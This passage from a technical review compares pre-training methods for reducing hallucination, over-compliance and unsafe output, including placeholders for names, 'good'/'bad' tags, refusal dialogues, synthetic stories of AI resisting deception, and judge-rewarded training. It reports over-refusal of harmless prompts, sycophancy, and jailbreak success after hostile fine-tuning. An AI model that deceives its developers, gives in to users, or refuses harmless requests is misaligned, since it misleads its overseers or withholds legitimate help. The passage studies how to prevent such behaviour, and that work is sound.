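| Database | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 | 54.5 |
| Database and documents | 48.8 | 51.8 | 27.8 | 86.5 |

The database did better on obscure subjects and difficult questions, while documents did better on the other two tests. Documents alone greatly improved results on all four, so the benefit of changing pre-training is much smaller than a comparison with the unaided baseline suggests. SimpleQA is meant to measure what models remember, but the small lookup model had a database of 240 million facts when it matched GPT-4o mini and beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a public leaderboard.

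The original design also handles a narrow range of questions. Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026), in *Search From the Start*, tested Zhao and colleagues' released model on eight question sets. It scored 25.6% on PopQA, whose questions come from facts in the same entity-relation form as the model's database. It never scored above 1.1% on four sets that require combining several facts. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) objects that databases of raw text compress poorly and are hard to scale to large corpora. Feldman and colleagues, however, built an index of 2.2 billion facts, though they had to compress it more heavily to fit it in memory.

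### Replacing names with placeholders

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues replace names in the training text with placeholders, so "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" might become "PERSON74 was born in GPE861", where GPE stands for a country, state or city. A name keeps its placeholder throughout a document but can get a different one in the next. Since PERSON74 stands for many people across the corpus, the model can't accumulate facts about any of them. It can still learn how births, marriages and wars are usually described, and how to follow a person through a document.

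The same name-recognition software processes the training text and, later, every question, document and answer. It leaves dates, numbers and pronouns unchanged, and pronouns can reveal a person's gender. It also treats "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" as two different people.

Cohen and colleagues trained pairs of models with 135 million to 3 billion parameters on 2.5 to 20 billion tokens. The two models in each pair had the same design and training settings. The table shows the results for the 1.7-billion-parameter pair trained on 20 billion tokens. FEVER tests whether a model can check a claim against evidence, and HaluBench tests whether it can detect unsupported answers. FEVER results are F1 scores, and the rest are percentages of correct answers.

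| Test | Ordinary text | Placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA, from memory | 33.8 | 3.7 |
| SQuAD, from memory | 27.5 | 1.9 |
| LAMA, with evidence | 38.9 | 45.6 |
| SQuAD, with evidence | 49.8 | 56.7 |
| Natural Questions, with evidence | 25.9 | 30.6 |
| FEVER, with evidence | 86.0 | 95.1 |
| HaluBench, with evidence | 70.4 | 80.3 |

The loss of recall is partly built into the system. The software can restore a name only if it replaced that name in the question or the documents. If neither mentions Hawaii, the model has no placeholder to use, whatever its weights contain. Some information about names survived. A linear classifier identified the entity from the models' activations 52.1% of the time, compared with 78.4% for ordinary models.

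The baseline was also surprisingly weak at using evidence, which made it a weak comparison for the placeholder model. Its accuracy on LAMA rose only from 33.8% to 38.9% when it received the relevant facts. More training text didn't reliably help either. The earlier pair, trained on only 2.5 billion tokens, scored higher on LAMA with evidence, at 43.2% and 48.5%. That pair was trained on Wikipedia and news articles, while the later ones used a broader mixture, so the type of text may matter as much as the amount.

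### Abstention and unsupported answers

The placeholder models were also better calibrated on questions with evidence. Cohen and colleagues took the probability of an answer's first token as the model's confidence. At 20 billion tokens, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 7.6 percentage points, versus 10.4 for the baseline. A correct answer received more confidence than a wrong one 80.6% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the baseline. This is consistent with Kalai and colleagues' theorem, which concerns how closely a model fits the original text, because the placeholder models fit different text, which lacks most of the facts about named people and places.

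Better confidence scores should make it easier to teach a model when to abstain. Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned each model on some of the LAMA training questions and tested it on others. They then changed the target for each wrong answer to "I don't know the answer" and trained the model again. If precision and recall mean the same as in the IDK-tuning tests, the 1.7-billion-parameter baseline then got about 26% of questions right and 25% wrong, while the placeholder model got about 29% right and 10% wrong. Averaged over all five model sizes, the paper's table gives F1 scores of 28.0 for the baselines and 34.1 for the placeholder models, while its text gives 23.2 and 29.0. The table's averages match its rows, and both sets of figures put the placeholder models about six points ahead.

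With passages from a keyword search of Wikipedia, the 10-billion-token placeholder model scored 44.9 on Natural Questions and abstained on 19% of questions. Its baseline scored 35.7 and abstained on 11%. Cohen and colleagues then let the models choose whether to search. The placeholder model searched on 56% of questions, compared with 41% for the baseline, and gave fewer unsupported answers (13.2%, compared with 21.5%). It also gave fewer unsupported answers on TriviaQA (11.4%, compared with 18.7%) and FEVER (8.6%, compared with 14.9%).

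The TriviaQA result is hard to reconcile with the loss of recall. The placeholder model scored 61.7 but searched on only 49% of questions. Even if it answered all of those correctly, the other 12.7 points would have to come from questions where it did not search, which is about a quarter of the points available on them. A model that recalls under 4% of facts on LAMA should not be able to do that. Recall may have survived better on TriviaQA, or some evidence may have reached the model without a search, but the published results do not show which.

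### Whether lost knowledge explains the gains

At 10 billion tokens, the placeholder models had a pre-training loss of 2.26 on held-out text, compared with 0.95 for the baseline. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the placeholder models did better despite a harder task. But the two losses come from different texts, and placeholders add uncertainty that no model could remove. If the software picks each new name's identifier at random from the 100 available, the expected loss on that identifier is at least ln 100, or about 4.6. The baseline's loss is also oddly low. It corresponds to a perplexity of 2.6, while Feldman and colleagues' 360-million-parameter baseline had a perplexity of 14.0 on simple encyclopedia articles. Different tokenizers and test texts could explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

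Cohen and colleagues also trained models on text corrupted in other ways, to check whether any disruption would help. On Natural Questions with retrieved passages, masking random tokens raised the score from 35.7 to 36.9, hiding whole spans of text raised it to 37.5, and swapping each name for a random name of the same type raised it to 38.1. Placeholders raised it to 44.9. The name swap is the most informative comparison because it also breaks the link between a person and the facts about them. If breaking that link were enough, swapping should have worked nearly as well as placeholders. One possible reason it didn't is that placeholders keep each person distinct within a document, while random swaps may not have.

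Two further experiments suggest that a model can gain much of the benefit while keeping most of its knowledge. The table shows average accuracy for 1.7-billion-parameter models, first with evidence provided and then from memory.

| Training text | With evidence | From memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 43.1 | 34.1 |
| Half of detected names replaced | 44.5 | 20.9 |
| Three-quarters replaced | 47.3 | 9.0 |
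| All replaced | 48.1 | 2.9 |
| Ordinary text, then placeholders | 46.8 | 28.5 |

The model that switched to placeholders partway gained 3.7 of the 5.0 points available with evidence and lost only 5.6 of the 31.2 points of recall. A model can apparently learn to use evidence better while still remembering facts. However, Cohen and colleagues did not report a control that continued training on ordinary text for the same time, so extra training may account for some of the gain.

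Some of the other improvements are hard to connect with evidence. On PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning and rarely mentions names, accuracy rose from 75.0% to 80.7% at 20 billion tokens. The lookup models showed no such general improvement over their baselines. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, the 1-billion-parameter placeholder model averaged 65.8, compared with 64.4 for its baseline. The placeholder models may have used the capacity they saved on names to learn other things, but the experiments don't isolate that effect.

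Errors in name recognition raise further doubts. In one published example, the software mistook "microwave" for a product name, so the question became whether "a PRODUCT195" would heat a brick faster than a glass of water. The model correctly answered "no" with 61% probability, although nothing in the question revealed what the product was. The paper also has reporting errors other than the F1 mismatch. In the corruption experiment, the FEVER scores for the placeholder model and its baseline match those from the smaller 2.5-billion-token setting, not the 10-billion-token one. The 43.1 and 48.1 in the table above should be 50.6 and 55.6 if they average the four tests the paper lists, though the gap is five points either way.

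Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's training questions, which makes it difficult to predict how a general assistant would behave. Ponkshe and colleagues' results show that later training can greatly change such a comparison. They inserted web searches and their results into ordinary training documents, and excluded the results from the loss. Their largest model had 3.3 billion parameters and processed about 100 billion tokens, and its baseline used the same amount of computation on plain text. With search results supplied, the search-trained model averaged 32.0% on eight question sets and the baseline 23.9%. Fine-tuning both models on many examples of searching raised the scores to 39.4% and 36.9%, which reduced the lead from 8.1 points to 2.5. With a more typical fine-tuning mixture, the lead was still 6.2 points.

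### Trusting evidence that is false

FaithEval's documents are wrong, so relying on them counts as over-compliance. Cohen and colleagues did not run FaithEval, but they tested their models on several kinds of imperfect evidence. When the search failed to find the relevant passage, the 10-billion-token placeholder model scored 62.7 and its baseline 54.3. In another test, the two models scored almost the same with complete evidence, 92.0 for the placeholder model and 91.2 for the baseline. Cutting the evidence short reduced the scores to 86.1 and 82.3, and adding irrelevant or misleading sentences reduced them to 82.6 and 78.5. The placeholder model also abstained on 23% of questions, compared with 14% for the baseline.

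These are good results for incomplete or cluttered evidence, but they show little about how the models handle false evidence. The last test added both misleading and irrelevant sentences to the original evidence, so the models could often still find the right answer in the original. In FaithEval, by contrast, a passage may contain only the wrong answer.

Placeholders should make such passages harder to resist. If a document makes false claims about Marie Curie, the model sees a placeholder such as PERSON12 instead of her name, so it can't check the claims against anything it learned about her in training. It might still abstain if the passage contradicts itself. The model may still be able to reject false premises about ordinary things. It can learn that cats have no feathers, for example, because "cat" is not a name and so isn't replaced. Correct evidence can also expose a false premise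 about a named event. One HaluBench question asks who was president during the San Francisco earthquake of 1925, and both models rejected the proposed answer when the evidence stated that the earthquake happened in 1906.

To test the effect of false evidence, Ponkshe and colleagues took 1,000 facts from the training documents and had another model rewrite the supporting evidence to back a wrong value, such as 1889 instead of 1879 for Albert Einstein's year of birth. They then subtracted the log probability of the false value from that of the true one, so a negative score means the model gave the false value a higher probability. The table shows these scores after search-heavy fine-tuning, along with the percentage of correct answers to false-premise questions from FreshQA, a set of questions about current facts.

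| Model size | False evidence: baseline | False evidence: search-trained | False premises: baseline | False premises: search-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400M | −1.07 | −1.46 | 6.5% | 3.2% |
| 1.4B | −0.82 | −1.47 | 6.5% | 2.4% |
| 3.3B | −0.57 | −0.93 | 5.6% | 3.2% |

All the models favoured the false value, but the search-trained ones did so more strongly, and the difference exceeds the margins of error at every size. The search-trained models also responded more strongly to correct evidence, so they seem to defer more to evidence in general. Ponkshe and colleagues present this as an advantage, since facts change and a model should be able to update its answers. That is reasonable when the source is reliable, but the model receives the same kind of text from unreliable sources.

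The search-trained models deferred more than their baselines only after both had learned to search during fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, they were no more easily misled than their baselines, and the largest scored −0.75 while its baseline scored −1.00. A test of the base models would have missed the difference, which is a reason to measure over-compliance again after post-training.

The results on false premises show the same pattern, but they are much weaker evidence. The percentages correspond to seven or eight correct answers from the baselines and three or four from the search-trained models, out of about 124 questions. Differences that small could be chance. More importantly, both kinds of model failed on more than 90% of these questions even with a search engine available.

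None of these groups tested how models respond to mistaken objections or harmful instructions. A user's objection is also a claim in the prompt, so training a model to rely more on its prompt might make it give in to users more easily, unless it also learns to treat retrieved documents differently from users' opinions.

A model also needs some knowledge of its own to notice that a document is wrong. Cohen and colleagues switched one model to placeholders partway through training, and it kept most of its recall while still using evidence better than the original. This model is a good candidate for a test like FaithEval, which would show whether its remaining knowledge helps it resist a false passage.

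## Labelling training text as good or bad

Labelling marks the parts of the training text that the model should not imitate, without removing facts as hiding names does. In 2023 Korbak and colleagues compared labelling with four other changes to the objective, and labelling did best overall. It cut the average toxicity score of generated text from 0.0141 to 0.0011 and lowered the score on a test of language understanding by less than a point. The experiment is dated, since its models had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.32 billion tokens, but later projects have used labelling on models more than ten times as large. Korbak and colleagues did not test factual errors or any form of over-compliance, and the later experiments mostly measure obedience to harmful instructions.

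### Five changes to the objective

All five objectives need a scorer that gives each sentence $s_i$, or each line of code, a number $R(s_i)$, with higher numbers for better text. Filtering averages the scores in each document, discards documents whose average is below a threshold, and repeats the rest until the model has processed the full number of tokens.

Conditional training keeps every document and puts a tag $c_i$ before each sentence, "good" if $R(s_i)$ reaches a threshold $\tau$ and "bad" otherwise. The loss is still the ordinary log loss, which now covers the tags as well as the text:

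$$L_{\text{cond}} = -\sum_i \log q(c_i, s_i \mid c_{<i}, s_{<i}).$$

Suppose a document contains "The bus was late again. The driver is an idiot." A classifier gives the first sentence a toxicity probability of 0.0002 and the second 0.95. The cut-off in the toxicity experiment was apparently about 0.0006, so the complaint about the bus gets a good tag and the insult gets a bad one. After training, software starts each new text with the good tag and blocks the model from producing either tag.

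The benefit depends on how accurate the classifier is. Suppose insults make up 10% of the sentences that could follow the complaint, and the classifier flags nine in ten insults and no harmless sentences. Out of 100 such sentences, the good tag precedes 90 harmless ones and one missed insult. A model that fits the tagged text well will then insult the driver about 1.1% of the time after a good tag, instead of 10%.

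Unlikelihood training uses the ordinary loss on good sentences and reverses it on bad ones, where it penalises the model for giving the actual words a high probability:

$$L_{\text{UL}} = -\sum_{i:\,R(s_i)>\tau} \log q(s_i \mid s_{<i}) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{i:\,R(s_i)\le\tau}\; \sum_{t \in s_i} \log\bigl(1 - q(x_t \mid x_{<t})\bigr).$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\alpha = 1$, the penalty for a word in a bad sentence is 2.30 if the model gave that word a probability of 0.9, but only 0.01 if the probability was 0.01. In "The driver is an idiot", the largest penalty may therefore fall on "is", even though nothing is wrong with that word.

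The last two objectives change the weight $m_t$. Reward-weighted regression multiplies the loss on each sentence by $\exp(R(s_i)/\beta)$. In the toxicity experiment, $\beta$ was 1 and $R$ was minus the probability of toxicity, so even the worst sentence kept 37% of the weight of a harmless one. Advantage-weighted regression does the same but first subtracts from $R$ the score the model predicted at that point in the text.

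### What each objective cost

Korbak and colleagues tried all five on three tasks, each with its own automatic scorer. One scorer was the toxicity classifier, another counted personal information such as names and email addresses, and the third counted violations of the standard style guide for Python code. They measured capability by divergence from GPT-3, or from a related code model for the Python task, and by fine-tuning the toxicity and personal-information models on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. The table gives average GLUE scores. An untrained network averaged 53.4.

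| Objective | Toxicity | Personal information |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log loss | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted | 58.2 | 70.1 |

Conditional training had the best trade-off between unwanted text and divergence. On toxicity, it had the lowest score and the smallest divergence of the five objectives. Only filtering reduced style violations more, but filtering had the largest divergence on personal information and code. The two weighted losses barely reduced unwanted text. Their poor GLUE scores on toxicity may be partly due to batch size, because those runs used batches 16 times as large as the others and so made a sixteenth as many updates. On personal information, where the batches were equal, both scored much higher.

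Conditional training also had drawbacks. Its output was less varied than the baseline's, and it did worse than the ordinary loss on tests of writing working code. Only filtering matched the ordinary loss on those tests. Conditional training was also still vulnerable to prompts designed to bring out unwanted text. Another language model searched for such prompts for ten rounds, and the scores for unwanted text were still rising at the end, though for toxicity and personal information they stayed well below the baseline's.

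Models produced less personal information when tagging started earlier in training. They produced about 1.3 items per 1,000 characters when the text was tagged throughout, 1.8 when tagging started halfway through, and 2.3 when it apparently covered only the last tenth.

### Why filtering loses useful text

A model trained on tagged text still learns grammar and facts from sentences tagged as bad, whereas filtering discards a whole document when its average score is too low. The scorer for personal information counted the names of people, places and organisations, so filtering probably removed the documents richest in facts. Filtering also leaves the model with few examples of what it should avoid.

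Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, studied the problem in an artificial world of drugs and their effects. They wanted models to answer questions about side effects but refuse to name a drug that would cause a given harm. When they removed only the training text that went from harm to drug, models still worked out the answer from harmless statements such as "drug B leads to heart failure", and 30.6% of attacks that supplied the start of a reply succeeded. Removing every mention of a harmful effect brought the attack success rate close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

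Developers still filter training text, partly for reasons other than shaping the model's behaviour. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data before pre-training. It also describes training a separate safety model from the pre-trained checkpoint and using it as one of two teachers for the final model.

### Safety labels in larger models

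*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal et al., 2025) combined labels with rewritten text to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Classifiers rated web text from 0 (safe) to 5. A language model rewrote text rated 1 to 3, adding explanations of the risks, and turned text rated 4 or 5 into dialogues in which one speaker refuses a harmful request. It then rewrote those dialogues as educational articles about ethics.

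After ordinary safety training, nearly all attacks failed on every version of the model. The versions differed after the team fine-tuned them on school mathematics, which tends to erode safety training. The table shows the percentage of attacks that then succeeded and the average accuracy on nine standard benchmarks.

| Pre-training text | Attacks succeeding | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8 | 42.8 |
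| Only text rated 0 | 43.8 | 42.7 |
| With rewritten text | 33.6 | 43.5 |
| With refusal dialogues too | 25.1 | not given |
| With ethics articles too | 20.0 | 42.9 |

Filtering alone made the model easier to attack but hardly changed its benchmark scores. Maini and colleagues also inserted a warning tag at random places in unsafe text, with the tags making up 5% of its length. While the finished model writes, a search procedure called SafeBeam considers several continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the tag. The tags, apparently together with SafeBeam, lowered the attack success rate to 8.4%. Adding the tags only during instruction tuning left it at about 30%.

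Some losses don't show in the benchmark average. Accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 35.2% to 33.3%, and on school mathematics from 7.0% to 4.7%. Differences this small could be due to chance, and repeating the runs would take a lot of computing power. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that one run with a model of this size takes about a week on 32 high-end processors.

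Refusals of harmless requests could be a larger problem. Maini and colleagues found no increase in refusals on 300 harmless requests that looked harmful. But when Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested the released model in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), it refused 33.2% of harmless prompts. Much of the problem seems to come from post-training, because their own instruction tuning cut this rate to 17.3%, though it also let more attacks succeed.

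Maini and colleagues placed the warning tag at random, so it could appear before the unsafe passage it was meant to mark. Li and colleagues instead inserted a "safe" or "unsafe" label after every segment of up to about 100 words, and ended the text after an unsafe label. A model trained this way labels its own output as it writes and stops after an unsafe label. They compared a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on the labels in both pre-training and post-training with one trained on them only in post-training. Including the labels in pre-training raised the share of unsafe responses that the model flagged from 80.4% to 91.2%, but lowered the share of flagged responses that were actually unsafe from 97.8% to 94.9%.

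The verdicts also held up better under hostile fine-tuning. Afterwards, 7% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with more than 75% for both an ordinary model and Maini and colleagues' model. That result depends on the developer mixing some safety examples into the attacker's data and prompting the model to begin with a verdict. Without those two measures, the rate was 79.5%.

### Labels for source and reliability

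A document's web address is a label that no one has to add, and it often gives some indication of the document's reliability. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put the address before each document and dropped it near the end of training so that the model would also work without one. This sped up pre-training by as much as 33% compared with the standard method, and prompting with a suitable address reduced harmful output.

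Broad labels seem less useful for learning than detailed ones. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), only fine-grained labels sped up training, but a model given both URLs and detailed quality scores ended up about as good as one given neither. Models can also come to depend on labels. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found, in experiments with artificial languages, that labels made models worse at working out a text's hidden properties from a short context. That is a concern for assistants, because users' questions are often short and carry no label.

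*It's All Training* (2026) comes closest to labelling statements by reliability. The team, led by the French company PleIAs, used language models to turn about 58,000 Wikipedia articles into questions, reasoning and answers, with symbols in the reasoning that mark claims as certain or uncertain. When the largest model they trained described a subject, its factual score was 0.50 if symbols of certainty dominated its reasoning and 0.41 if symbols of doubt did. The smallest model, with 56 million parameters, scored 0.17 in both cases.

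The designers also trained a 600-million-parameter model on the same questions and answers without the reasoning. Its accuracy on open-ended tests was 22.0%, compared with 24.3% for the full version, and it lost 9.1 points on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. But it gained 3.9 points on ConflictQA, where the supplied evidence conflicts with what a model learned in training. Because the designers removed all the reasoning, the comparison doesn't show what the symbols contributed.

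Reliability labels can steer a model away from myths that the corpus marks as false, but it follows from Kalai and colleagues' theorem that they can't supply missing facts. In the unknown birthday example, true documents containing all 365 dates would be tagged good, so a well-fitted model would still guess after that tag. For the model to abstain, the corpus would need passages in which someone admits not knowing the answer, and the scorer would have to rate them higher.

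Reliability is also harder to score than toxicity. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) labels each step of a model's reasoning by the share of its claims that retrieved evidence supports. Removing material from unreliable steps raised the average share of supported claims from 67.8% to 79.8%. The paper applies these labels in later supervised training, which involves far less text to check than a pre-training corpus.

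### Recognising over-compliance in ordinary text

A toxicity classifier can usually judge a sentence on its own, but identifying over-compliance requires knowing what someone asked and what is true. For example, "You're right, I was mistaken" is over-compliant only if the speaker had been correct. Most web text also contains no request. Rewarding expressions of doubt would not solve this, because such phrases were often just polite in Chen and colleagues' Classical Chinese corpus.

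Simpler scorers also make odd mistakes. While choosing a scorer, Maini and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B rated a student's article about motorised sunglasses 4 out of 5 for danger, citing self-harm and radiation exposure.

A developer could try scoring pre-training text for sycophancy the way Yang scored post-training data, using a direction in each model's internal activations that makes the model more or less sycophantic. However, the signal may be spread too thinly to label individual passages. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, removing more than 70% of a preference dataset at random left sycophancy unchanged. That dataset consists of paired responses, so the result may not hold for web text.

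Such labels are more promising in mid-training, because the text used there often includes instructions and replies. Huang and Cai also saw OLMo-3 7B start yielding much more to users' opinions during this stage. About 2,000 training steps later, the model began giving way more often when users challenged it without giving a reason. Its deference within a single message barely changed, so a scorer might need to distinguish these behaviours.

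Another approach is to write the kinds of exchange the corpus lacks and add them. Maini and colleagues did this for harmful requests by adding refusal dialogues, which accounted for 8.5 points of the fall in successful attacks. *It's All Training* extends the idea to questions the model doesn't know the answer to and questions with false premises. A fifth of its questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge, and some are deliberately absurd. It argues that a corpus in which every question has a confident answer would teach a model always to answer.

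Their largest model declined to describe 67% of subjects missing from its training articles and 20% of those included. A web-trained model with a similar number of active parameters declined 7% of the missing subjects, but its training data probably covered many of them, and 81% of its checkable claims were correct. The designers did not train a model without the refusals and corrections, so the effect of including them is unknown. The method also limits a model's knowledge to the chosen articles, and the models did poorly on tests of broad web knowledge.

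Stories about well-behaved AI systems can also help. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems resist temptations such as deceiving their developers. The resulting base model picked the bad option in 9% of two-option test questions, compared with 45% for the baseline. Filtering out most discussion of AI lowered the rate only to 31%.

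The synthetic documents covered the same scenarios as those questions, but the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on questions they didn't cover. After identical post-training and with a prompt asking for good behaviour, the rate was 9% with the documents and 34% without them. Average accuracy on seven capability tests fell from 49% to 45%, and accuracy on everyday physical reasoning fell from 66% to 55%. Adding the documents only in the last tenth or hundredth of training lowered the average by about two points instead of four.

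Minder and colleagues used ordinary passages that contain no request. They inserted short first-person comments in which an imagined assistant judges the preceding text against a written set of principles. The comments appeared in about 10% of documents and added only 0.55% to the training text, but a much larger model had to write them for 51 million documents. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with them from the start chose the risky option in moral dilemmas about 18 percentage points less often than its matched baseline. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model and a fifth of the text, the difference was only about 2 points, so small experiments may underestimate such methods. General capabilities dropped slightly when the comments appeared in the final phase of pre-training, but otherwise did not decline.

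The improvement on dilemmas appeared only when post-training used responses in the same voice as the comments. Most of it did not appear with ordinary instruction data, so a developer would need to change both pre-training and post-training. The dilemmas also differ from the situations in which assistants usually over-comply. Tice and colleagues included sycophancy among their topics, but their headline rates combine it with deception and power-seeking. Neither team's main results cover false premises or users who dispute a correct answer.

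## Replacing imitation with rewards from a judge model

A model trained on labelled text still learns to imitate whatever follows the good tag. Self-Improving Pretraining instead trains the model to favour continuations that a stronger model judges better. Tan and colleagues, at Meta's research lab FAIR, published the method in January 2026 and later made it the first part of *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 57.6 on factuality, compared with 44.0 after ordinary training on the same text, and its standard benchmark scores also improved. The method takes more computation. In the factuality run, a judge of about 120 billion parameters made more than one judgement for every token of text that the model learned to continue. The tests cover factual errors and unsafe text, but not whether the model gives in to a mistaken user.

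### One unsafe prefix, step by step

The method splits each document into a prefix and a suffix of the next 128 tokens. The candidate continuations are the original suffix, a rewrite by a post-trained model, and one or more attempts by the model in training. Early in training, the model's attempts are poor, so the judge mostly picks the original or the rewrite. It picks the model's attempts more often as training goes on.

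Not every run used all three kinds of candidate. The main safety run compared the original suffix with 16 attempts, while the factuality and quality runs compared 16 attempts only with one another. Only some of the safety experiments used rewrites. Llama 3.1 8B refused to rewrite unsafe text, so Tan and colleagues had to fine-tune it to do so.

The judge labels each continuation safe or unsafe, or gives it a factuality score. It also compares the quality of continuations in pairs, and each continuation's quality score is the share of comparisons it wins. The reward is the sum of the two scores.

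Suppose a forum post says that everyone from a certain village is a thief and that one of them has just moved in next door. The prefix ends with "Yesterday I". With only three attempts, the scores might look like this.

| Candidate | Safety | Quality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: the writer threatens the neighbour | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Attempt A: the writer goes over to say hello | 1 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
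| Attempt B: the same few words over and over | 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Attempt C: a clumsy insult | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Tan and colleagues tried two ways of learning from such scores. Reward-filtered training takes the best candidate, here attempt A, and applies the ordinary log loss to it as if it had been in the document. Online DPO (direct preference optimisation) uses both the best candidate, $y^+$, and the worst, $y^-$. The standard DPO loss is

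$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{q(y^+ \mid x)}{q_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{q(y^- \mid x)}{q_0(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $x$ is the prefix, $q_0$ is a fixed reference copy of the model, $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Before the model has moved away from the reference copy, the bracket is zero and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. With $\beta$ = 0.1, doubling the probability of attempt A and halving that of attempt C lowers the loss to 0.63. The method is "online" because the model keeps writing new attempts as it learns.

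Unlike filtering, the method keeps the hostile prefix in the training data, so the model is trained to turn away from it. Online DPO also supplies negative examples, which Kalavasis and colleagues' theorem requires. These rejected continuations are only a rough substitute for the theorem's examples, because the judge can be wrong and the worst of several good attempts may contain no error.

### What the factuality reward encourages

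The factuality judge uses the original suffix as a reference. It gives 1 for no hallucination, 0.5 for a possible one and 0 for a definite one. In the unknown birthday example, a wrong date contradicts the reference and should score 0, while the right date or no date scores 1. Guessing a date would therefore score 1/365 on average, so this reward, unlike log loss, strongly favours leaving the date out.

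However, a model could raise its factuality score by becoming vague, because it gets the full score for leaving out the date even when it could have stated it correctly. Only the quality comparison could favour the more informative sentence, and its first criterion is coherence.

The reward has a more serious weakness when the prefix contains a false premise. The judge is told to count a statement as correct if the original text supports it, and the original text includes the prefix. If the prefix makes a false claim about Marie Curie, a continuation that builds on the claim can pass as accurate. The judge may also use its general knowledge, so it might still object, but its instructions don't require it to. This reward could reduce invented facts while encouraging the deference to misleading passages that FaithEval measures.

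The safety reward has a different weakness, because the safety judge scores the continuation without the prefix. "Yes, that would work" looks harmless on its own, even if it answers a question about poisoning someone.

### Results against ordinary training

All the main experiments continued training an existing 1.4-billion-parameter Llama model. The table compares the factuality run with ordinary training on the same text. The FActScore and HaluEval figures are win rates against the original model, so 50 means no difference. They are not comparable with the FActScore percentages for Zhao and colleagues' lookup models.

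| Test | Original model | Ordinary training | Factuality reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing web text | 36.6 | 35.4 | 63.5 |
| FActScore biographies | 50.0 | 48.9 | 69.3 |
| HaluEval dialogue | 50.0 | 50.8 | 54.6 |
| HaluEval questions | 50.1 | 51.4 | 58.5 |
| HaluEval summaries | 50.0 | 61.5 | 84.7 |
| TruthfulQA, single answer | 22.4 | 21.5 | 27.7 |
| TruthfulQA, several answers | 35.9 | 35.5 | 42.5 |
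| Factuality average | 42.3 | 44.0 | 57.6 |
| Eight standard benchmarks | 47.6 | 46.8 | 50.5 |

The benchmarks show no loss of general ability. The largest gain was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, where accuracy rose from 59.6% to 70.3%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed, from 26.7% to 27.9%, and both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing. Tan and colleagues don't report perplexity or the variety of the model's text, and they ran no open-ended recall test such as TriviaQA. These measures would be the most likely to reveal whether the model had become vaguer or narrower. Their FActScore judge was also instructed not to penalise generic answers, so a vague biography could beat a detailed one with a mistake in it.

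In the safety run, the average safety score reached 91.1, compared with 76.9 for the original model and 75.5 after ordinary training on the same text. In most of the tests behind this average, the model has to continue toxic or hostile text. The test closest to measuring over-compliance is XSTest, which includes direct requests for harmful help. The model responded safely to 49.0% of those requests, compared with 35.0% after ordinary training, so about half its responses were still unsafe.

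### How much of the gain came from the reward

For safety, most of the improvement came from rewriting the training text. When Tan and colleagues trained the model on rewritten suffixes with the ordinary log loss and no judge, its safety score rose from 75.5 to 86.5. That is 11 of the 15.6 points the full method gained over ordinary training.

The experiments that trained models from scratch support the same conclusion. Safety scores were 85.2 with ordinary training, 96.7 with training on rewrites, and 97.5 with reward-filtered training, in which the judge chose between a rewrite and the model's own attempt. The judge's choices therefore added less than a point to safety, although a judge had also helped train the rewriter. They improved quality much more. In comparisons with the original Llama model, the model trained on rewrites wrote the better continuation of ordinary text only 1.6% of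 the time, while the model trained with the judge did so 32.4% of the time.

Tan and colleagues did not test factuality in models trained from scratch, so it is unknown whether this reward would reduce factual errors in them. It is also unknown how much of the factuality gain rewrites alone could have achieved.

A model can also score high on safety while producing poor text. The model trained from scratch in the ordinary way scored higher on safety than the fully trained original, 85.2 against 76.9, but its text was almost always worse. The model trained on a single attempt per prefix with no judge collapsed into meaningless strings of words and symbols. Its safety score reached 99.5, the highest in that set of experiments, while its average on the standard benchmarks fell to 29.5. It probably collapsed because a model imitating its own output gets no outside information to correct its random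 drift.

### What the judging costs

Comparing every pair among 16 attempts takes 120 comparisons, and the factuality run needed another 16 ratings, for a total of 136 verdicts for a 128-token suffix. Over 2,000 updates with 256 prefixes each, that comes to about 70 million verdicts from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. The model in training also had to write all the attempts.

Much of this overhead seems avoidable if factuality is the only aim. In the shortcut shown in the last row of the table, the judge compares each attempt only with the original suffix.

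| Attempts per prefix | Quality comparisons | Factuality average | Quality win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 46.2 | 65.2 |
| 4 | 6 | 48.8 | 69.0 |
| 8 | 28 | 56.9 | 83.1 |
| 16 | 120 | 57.6 | 84.0 |
| 8, with the shortcut | 8 | 55.7 | 64.2 |

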